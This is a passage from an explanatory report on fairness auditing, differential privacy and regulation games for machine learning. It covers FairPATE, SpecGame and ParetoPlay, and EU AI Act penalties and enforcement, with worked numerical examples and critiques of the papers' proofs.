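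A company that gives genuine answers during an audit can still change its decisions afterwards. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much a company could later widen the gap between groups without contradicting any of its answers. If a bank has 1,000 applicants in each group and approves 60% and 40%, it could still widen the gap by 60 points after an audit of 200 well-chosen applicants. This worst case assumes that the bank can change any decision the auditor did not check and wants the gap to be as large as possible. Larger audits reduce how much the gap can widen, but they don't prevent it from widening unless they cover nearly every decision that matters.

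All these methods assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors who collude with the company and proposes checking each auditor's new reports against its earlier ones.

### Adding privacy

A regulator may want a model to protect its training data as well as treat groups alike. Differential privacy makes the first demand precise. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's record. A randomised training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *R*,

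$$P[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in R] + \delta.$$

With ε = 1, one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7, and with ε = 3, by at most about 20. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

Training methods achieve this by adding noise, which usually lowers accuracy. The noise can also change predictions and upset a balance between groups that the builder had arranged. A builder therefore has three competing objectives: accuracy, a small fairness gap γ and a small privacy budget ε.

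Engineers usually balance fairness, privacy and accuracy by optimising one and setting limits on the others as they see fit. They thereby decide a social question for everyone else, as they do when they choose a fairness formula. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023) object to this practice in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*. They would rather show decision makers the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable models in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

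Suppose three models have the same privacy budget. The first is 80% accurate with a 5-point fairness gap, the second is 85% accurate with a 10-point gap, and the third is 79% accurate with an 8-point gap. The third is not on the frontier because the first is more accurate and has a smaller gap. Choosing between the first two requires a judgment about how much accuracy to give up for fairness, which can't be calculated. Yaghini's later regulation games start from this frontier.

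To find the frontier, Yaghini and his co-authors adopt a principle they call impartiality, under which the design of a training process should not favour one objective over another. In practice, this mostly concerns where in the process the fairness step goes.

### The privacy cost of balancing the data first

An obvious approach is to balance the dataset and then train privately on what remains. Yaghini and colleagues proved that this can weaken the privacy guarantee. For two groups, and a balancing method that removes surplus records in a fixed order, a training method with budget ε ends up with a guarantee of only *K*ε, where

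$$K = 2 + \left\lceil \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If γ = 0.1, the fraction is about 0.22, which rounds up to 1, so *K* = 3 and a budget of 2 becomes 6. The limit on one person's influence rises from a factor of about 7 to a factor of about 400. The allowance δ grows as well, to $K e^{K\varepsilon}\delta$, or about 1,200 times its original size in this example.

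Balancing weakens the privacy guarantee because whether one person's record is included can depend on who else is in the data. If one more person joins the smaller group, the balanced dataset gains that record and may also have room for two more from the larger group. Adding one person then changes three records, while the original guarantee covered a change of one. The theorem gives an upper limit on the privacy loss, so the real loss may be smaller, but a builder can't use the theorem to promise anything better than that limit.

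Steps taken after private training don't have this problem, because processing a private output without using the private data cannot make it less private.

### FairPATE and FairDP-SGD

FairPATE, the authors' main method, handles privacy and fairness at the same point. It builds on PATE, an earlier method that Papernot helped to develop. The builder splits the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers then label examples from a public dataset as follows:

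1. Each teacher votes for a label. The system adds noise to the highest vote count and refuses to answer if the result is below a threshold.
2. If the result passes, the system adds fresh noise to all the counts and picks the winner.
3. The system works out what the gap between groups would be if it gave this answer, and refuses if the gap would break γ. It skips this check at the start, when it has too few answers to estimate the gap.

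A "student" model learns from the labelled examples and is the only model put into use. Each person's record affects one teacher and so at most one vote, and the noise helps to hide that vote. When the teachers agree strongly, an answer reveals little about any of them and uses little of the privacy budget. The student also rejects queries if answering them would exceed the fairness limit γ.

Yaghini and colleagues say that FairPATE saves privacy budget when it refuses queries for fairness, and can use what it saves to answer others. Their argument seems incomplete. The fairness check cannot add to the privacy loss from the vote, because it uses only the noisy result. But the vote happens before the check, and a refusal can reveal which label won, so it isn't clear why a refused query should use less of the budget than an answered one.

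Their second method, FairDP-SGD, adapts the most common form of private training, which limits how far any one example can move the model's weights and adds noise to each update. FairDP-SGD adds a penalty for the largest gap between groups, measured on public data so that the measurement uses none of the privacy budget. It refuses queries in the same way once the model is in use.

The trade-off shows up on UTKFace, a set of face photographs from which the models predict gender, with race as the protected attribute. At ε = 3, relaxing γ from 0.05 to 0.1 raises FairPATE's coverage, the share of queries it answers, from 84% to 89%, and raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

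The next table compares the two methods on UTKFace and on ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. For each pair of rows, the authors prioritised one objective and then chose the most accurate model.

| Dataset and priority | Method | ε | Gap | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST, fairness | FairPATE | 2.88 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 62% |
| | FairDP-SGD | 1.0 | 0.01 | 85.4% | 64% |
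| ColorMNIST, privacy | FairPATE | 1.0 | 0.10 | 73.8% | 100% |
| | FairDP-SGD | 1.0 | 0.10 | 88.8% | 100% |
| ColorMNIST, accuracy | FairPATE | 2.87 | 0.10 | 88.5% | 99% |
| | FairDP-SGD | 2.0 | 0.10 | 88.6% | 99% |
| UTKFace, fairness | FairPATE | 8.65 | 0.01 | 83.8% | 78% |
| | FairDP-SGD | 8.0 | 0.01 | 81.2% | 72% |
| UTKFace, privacy | FairPATE | 2.0 | 0.13 | 74.0% | 98% |
| | FairDP-SGD | 2.0 | 0.15 | 75.3% | 99% |

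FairPATE does better than FairDP-SGD on UTKFace when the privacy budget is large and the fairness limit is strict. On ColorMNIST at ε = 1, FairDP-SGD scores 88.8% to FairPATE's 73.8%. This FairDP-SGD model also beats FairPATE's most accurate ColorMNIST model on privacy, accuracy and coverage, with an equal fairness gap, so that FairPATE model is not on the frontier by the paper's own definition. Impartiality is a sensible guide to design, but following it doesn't guarantee that a method reaches the frontier, and a measured frontier reflects only the methods that have been tried.

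A regulator who cannot see a company's private data may be able to use a frontier from similar data. The frontiers for UTKFace and FairFace, another set of face photographs, had nearly the same shape. But in both cases the task was to predict gender, with race as the protected attribute, and the shapes differed for other tasks.

### Is refusing to answer an acceptable route to parity?

Without refusals, FairDP-SGD made the fairness gap very small only when its predictions were nearly useless. Refusals avoid that, but they shift part of the harm to the people who get no answer.

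The bank from the start of this section could use them to remove its 20-point gap. The filter blocks approvals in group A and rejections in group B when they would widen the gap. If it withholds 20 of each, the bank answers 80 applicants in each group and approves 40 in each. Coverage is 80%, and the measured gap is zero.

The effect of refusing to answer depends on what happens to the other 40 people. If they get no loan, approvals in group A fall from 60 to 40 while group B still gets 40, so the bank reaches parity only by making group A worse off. If the bank's staff decide these cases and agree with the original model, group A gets 60 loans and group B gets 40, which restores the whole gap. Refusal helps group B only if the second decision is better than the model's.

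The filter's decisions also depend on the order in which people apply. Suppose it has approved 11 of 19 applicants from group A, or 58%, and 54% of everyone else. One more approval would bring group A to 60% and widen the gap to six points, above the limit of γ = 0.05. The next group A applicant whom the model would approve therefore gets no answer, though an identical applicant who came earlier may have got a loan.

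Yaghini and colleagues tested FairPATE on chest X-rays, with race as the protected attribute. In medicine, sending uncertain cases to a doctor is reasonable, and FairPATE's first check does roughly that. The fairness check is harder to defend there because, if a disease is more common in one group, demographic parity can make the system withhold correct positive results when that group has already had too many. The researchers acknowledge that other definitions of fairness would require changes to their algorithms.

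An auditor who sees only the answered queries would give the bank a perfect score in both versions of the example. A company that uses refusals should therefore have to report its coverage for each group and the final outcome for everyone who applied.

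## How should regulators set penalties for breaking fairness and privacy limits?

If a fine is too small, a company can pay it and keep breaking the limits, but if it is too large, the company may leave the market. In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for penalties between these extremes by simulating SpecGame, a game between one builder and two regulators.

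### The players and what each wants

SpecGame is a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in turn and each sees the earlier moves. In the main version, the regulators lead. The fairness regulator announces γ, the largest gap between groups it will accept, and the privacy regulator announces ε, the largest privacy budget it will allow. These limits are the specification. The builder then releases a model, and the regulators measure it and announce penalties. The cycle repeats indefinitely, and later losses count less than earlier ones.

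Each player tries to make its own loss as small as possible. A regulator has a loss only when the model exceeds its limit:

$$\ell_{\text{fair}} = \max(0,\ \hat\gamma - \gamma), \qquad \ell_{\text{priv}} = \max(0,\ \hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon),$$

where the hats mark measured values. The penalty is this loss multiplied by a rate that the regulator chooses, $C_{\text{fair}}$ or $C_{\text{priv}}$. The builder's loss is its error rate plus both penalties:

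$$\ell_{\text{build}} = \text{error} + \lambda_{\text{fair}}\, C_{\text{fair}}\, \ell_{\text{fair}} + \lambda_{\text{priv}}\, C_{\text{priv}}\, \ell_{\text{priv}}.$$

The two λs convert penalties into the same units as error, and only the builder knows their true values. A penalty could be a fine, but a watchdog's report that drives away some of the builder's customers would also count.

For models that predict gender from face photographs, Yaghini and colleagues estimated λ_fair at 0.3 and λ_priv at 0.01, and settled on penalty rates of 3 for fairness and 1.5 for privacy. Suppose a builder exceeds γ by 0.03 and ε by 1. The penalties add

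$$0.3 \times 3 \times 0.03 + 0.01 \times 1.5 \times 1 = 0.027 + 0.015 = 0.042$$

to its loss, so breaking the limits pays only if it cuts the error rate by more than 4.2 percentage points.

The penalty rate has to be high enough to outweigh what the builder gains by exceeding the limit. At these values, each extra unit of ε counts against the builder as much as 1.5 points of error. If the first extra unit would cut error by 2 points, the builder exceeds the limit and keeps raising ε until another unit would cut error by only 1.5 points. A rate that outweighs the 2-point gain keeps the builder at the limit. Raising the rate further should change nothing, because a builder that complies incurs no penalty at any rate.

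It is hard to study excessive penalties with SpecGame because the builder can only choose which model to release and cannot leave. A real company might leave because it fears that a regulator will measure its model wrongly, or because complying makes the product unprofitable. The simulations therefore don't show what penalty would drive companies away.

### Estimating how much a penalty matters

The regulators don't know the λs, so they estimate them from models they train on their own data. To estimate λ_priv, they take pairs of models with the same fairness gap but different values of ε, and calculate how much the error falls for each extra unit of ε. The estimate of 0.01 means that raising ε by one unit typically raises accuracy by one percentage point. The fairness estimate of 0.3 means that widening the permitted gap by 0.1 raises accuracy by about three points.

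These figures describe the technology, not the company. The procedure finds the λ at which the penalty would exactly cancel the builder's gain, which is a useful first guess at how strong a deterrent needs to be. But a rich company and a nearly bankrupt one would get the same estimate if their models had the same trade-offs, even though a €10 million fine would affect them very differently. Yaghini and colleagues expect errors of this kind, and have the regulators raise their rates if the builder still breaks a limit.

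### Nash and correlated equilibrium

A game is in a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time. If one goes and the other waits, neither gains by doing something else. But either driver could be the one to go, so there are two equilibria, and the drivers have no way to agree on one.

A traffic light solves the problem. A driver who sees green does best to go, because the other driver has red, and a driver who sees red does best to wait. This is a correlated equilibrium: a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring it as long as the others obey. If the signal recommends action *a* to player *i*, then for every alternative *a′*,

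$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(a, a_{-i}) \mid a\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(a', a_{-i}) \mid a\big],$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions recommended to everyone else. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but correlated equilibria generally take less computation to find.

Either kind of equilibrium can be bad for everyone. The players could settle on one model when another would be both fairer and more accurate. Yaghini and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping all the players on the Pareto frontier, which also serves as the shared signal.

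### ParetoPlay

They call the resulting search method ParetoPlay. It works as follows:

1. Before the game, train models at many combinations of γ and ε, calculate the frontier and share it with all the players.
2. The regulators choose their starting limits from the frontier.
3. The builder uses the frontier to estimate how small changes in γ and ε would affect its loss. It then moves both in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.
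4. The regulators take their turns. Each sets a penalty rate and adjusts its own parameter.
5. After each move, the player trains a new model at the new settings and adds the results to the shared pool. The players recalculate the frontier from this pool before the next move.
6. The size of the steps shrinks, and play returns to the builder.

The players estimate their losses by interpolating linearly between existing models, but the real model at a new setting may be worse than the estimate. Without the retraining in step 5, these errors would build up from one round to the next.

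The main text gives the factor for shrinking the steps as 1.5, but an appendix gives 0.67, or about 1/1.5. The appendix is almost certainly right, because multiplying by 1.5 would make the steps grow.

### What happened in the simulations

Yaghini and colleagues ran each experiment from five specifications. Most experiments used FairPATE, the group's method that can refuse queries, and in these the builder's loss weighted accuracy at 70% and coverage at 30%. A builder could therefore offset the example's penalty of 0.042 by gaining 6 points of accuracy or 14 points of coverage.

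In the first experiments, which had no penalties, every model builder broke the fairness limit or the privacy limit. These builders used FairPATE on three sets of face photographs and another private training method on handwritten digits. On the digits, the fairness gap fell below its limit, but the privacy parameter ε exceeded its own. Fairness there meant that privacy protection should not reduce accuracy much more for a rare digit than for a common one, so weakening the protection also improved fairness.

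This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because a builder that cares only about accuracy and coverage has no reason to respect a limit unless it is penalized for breaking it. It is still a fair warning to researchers who recommend a combination of γ and ε and assume companies will adopt it.

The order of moves also mattered. When the builder moved first, its models were on average 5 points more accurate, and the share of queries they answered was 5 points higher. The fairness gap rose by only 0.02, but ε rose by 4, which multiplies the limit on one person's influence by about 55. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a privacy guarantee 3.76 times worse than required when regulators did not specify their limits first.

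The advice that regulators announce their limits before companies choose their own seems sensible, but ParetoPlay may exaggerate the benefit of moving first. The first mover picks the starting point, and the steps soon become too small for the others to move far from it. Repeating the runs with steps that shrink more slowly would show how much of the advantage remains.

To choose the penalty rates, Yaghini and his coauthors tried values from 0.1 to 3 and looked for the "knee", the point after which a higher rate adds little compliance. Rates of 3 for fairness and 1.5 for privacy eliminated fairness violations without reducing accuracy. A lower fairness rate allowed up to 8% more coverage but widened the gaps between groups. These rates came from simulations rather than the paper's formula, which would set each rate at 1/λ, or about 3.3 for fairness and 100 for privacy.

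Higher penalty rates did not always help. Very high privacy rates, especially alongside low fairness rates, raised ε by 0.25 on average. Two regulators who set their penalties separately could therefore interfere with each other's goals.

In another experiment, the regulators started with penalties that were too weak and raised them in phases:

| Phase | Fairness rate | Privacy rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
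| 1 | 1 | 1 | Many games exceeded the fairness limit, by about 6 points |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | No fairness violations, but larger privacy violations |
| 3, according to the text | 3 | 4.5 | The last privacy violation ended |
| 3, according to the appendix | 4.5 | 3 | The same |

Raising a penalty in the last phase fixed a privacy problem, but the main text and the appendix differ on which penalty it was. The main text gives the privacy penalty, as one would expect. If the appendix is right that it was the fairness penalty, a real privacy regulator could hardly have predicted the result.

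### Does ParetoPlay reach an equilibrium?

Yaghini and colleagues state as a theorem that ParetoPlay finds a correlated equilibrium. In the proof, a builder reports a model that is not on the frontier. The other players retrain, recalculate and eventually find a better model that replaces it, so the builder gains nothing.

That argument covers moves off the frontier, but a correlated equilibrium also requires that no player would prefer another point on the frontier. A builder at γ = 0.05 and ε = 3 might prefer γ = 0.10 and ε = 5, which can also be on the frontier. The proof omits the inequality that would rule this out. The comparison with a traffic light is also loose, because a light gives each driver one instruction, while the players must choose among many points on the frontier.

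The paper only sketches an argument that ParetoPlay converges. The sketch relies on a standard result for methods that move downhill in steps. That result requires the steps to shrink slowly enough that their sizes add up to infinity. If each step is 0.67 times the previous one, the sizes add up to only about three times the first. The players will then stop moving whether or not they have reached an equilibrium, so the simulated games settling down is weak evidence that they reached one.

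Another strong assumption is that the players share a frontier, since a company would not normally give regulators its data. Yaghini and his co-authors argue that the players only need separate datasets drawn from the same kind of population. They tested this by giving the regulators FairFace and the builder UTKFace. The builder's model was about 2% more accurate than the regulators', but the games followed similar paths and the builder generally stayed within the limits.

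In one run, though, the regulators missed a violation because they judged the builder by a model they had trained themselves on FairFace. At the privacy budget in use, models trained on FairFace could not have a gap as large as the limit, however much the builder relaxed its fairness setting. The regulators therefore charged no penalty, even though the gap on UTKFace exceeded the limit. Testing the builder's own model on people like its real users would avoid this mistake.

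### Can a regulator measure ε?

Testing the builder's model works for the fairness gap, which depends on the model's answers. Testing works much less well for privacy, because ε describes the training process. Two identical models can have different values of ε if one was trained with added noise and the other was not.

An outside test can sometimes show that ε is too high. Suppose an auditor has a test for whether one person's record was in the training data. It gives a positive result for 60% of the models trained with the record and 5% of those trained without it. Ignoring the small allowance δ, differential privacy permits this only if

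$$0.60 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.05,$$

so ε must be at least ln 12, or about 2.5. If the limit is 2, the builder has broken it. But if the test fails, another test might still succeed, so failure doesn't show that the builder has complied. The auditor also needs many models trained with and without the record, and usually only the builder can provide them.

Yaghini and colleagues acknowledge that estimating ε from outside is nearly impossible with a reasonable number of samples, because the relevant privacy failures are rare. SpecGame assumes that the privacy regulator has an estimate. In the simulations, the regulators train their own models, so they know ε. A real regulator would need to inspect the training or receive a cryptographic proof of it, and such proofs are still slow even for simple models. Without either, it can't set a penalty in proportion to how far ε exceeds the limit.

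### Models in which regulators see less

Other researchers have studied limits on what regulators can see or are allowed to do. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) models a principal who regulates an agent's prediction algorithm without fully understanding it. For example, a lender might borrow more by using a model that underestimates credit risk, and the lender's regulator has to work out whether the model's complexity hides that motive.

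In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), Singh, Rodemann and colleagues replace fines with a bet. A company pays to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. Suppose entry costs €1 million, and a licence brings in €3 million if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A company with a 90% chance of passing expects to receive €2.7 million, so it enters. A company with a 30% chance expects €0.9 million and stays out. The regulator doesn't need to see inside the model, because the company uses its own knowledge of the model to decide whether to enter.

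Singh and colleagues proved that a licensing scheme can admit every compliant company and exclude every non-compliant one only if the set of non-compliant test results is closed and convex. Convexity means that a mixture of two non-compliant models must also be non-compliant. Demographic parity fails this condition when it limits the gap in approval rates whichever group is favoured. For example, a lender could have one model that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and another that does the reverse. If it used each model for half of its applicants, it would approve 50% of each group and comply. No set of licences can therefore enforce that limit perfectly. A limit on how far one named group may fall behind the other would meet the condition if the groups' shares of the population are fixed.

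SpecGame also assumes that regulators are willing to act. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game with users, developers and regulators in which regulators can be lenient and users can refuse to trust the system. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), regulators set a minimum level of safety for two companies at different points in the chain of development. A weak minimum can leave the technology less safe than no rule would, while a well-chosen one can benefit both companies because each knows that the other will keep to it. SpecGame has only one builder, so it can't capture either effect.

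### Penalties and audits in 2026

SpecGame's regulators measure the model in every round, but real ones may never look. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the chance of getting caught in a simple game. A company complies if

$$k < \rho\,(F + L),$$

where *k* is the cost of complying, *F* the fine, *L* the damage to its reputation, and ρ the probability that a breach happens and the regulator detects and punishes it. In an example with a fine of 2.5 billion rupees, reputational damage of 1 billion and a compliance cost of 100 million, the company complies if ρ is above about 3%. When fines are already this large, a regulator may gain more by improving detection than by raising them further.

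In the SpecGame example, the same adjustment lowers the builder's expected penalty from 4.2 points of error to about 0.6 if the chance of being penalized is 15%. To restore the original deterrent, the regulators would have to raise their rates from 3 and 1.5 to 20 and 10.

The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the cap is €300 million. Once a breach is serious enough to bring the maximum fine, making it worse does not increase the fine. Yaghini and colleagues leave open which values of γ and ε regulators can enforce when penalties are capped.

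The AI Act also doesn't set a fixed fine for each unit by which a model exceeds a limit. Fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and officials must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For other fines under the Act, officials also consider how many people the breach affected and how much damage those people suffered, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. SpecGame's penalty doesn't depend on how many people a model affects, but a builder can calculate it in advance, which is harder under the AI Act.

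The Commission can also fine a provider for supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is the same as for other breaches, so a company can't lower it by refusing an inspection. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

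The EU's rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in lending and hiring, are closer to the cases that Yaghini studies. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Because the companies hire their own auditors and set their own internal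 standards, the arrangement is closer to SpecGame's builder-led version, in which privacy was worse even with penalties.
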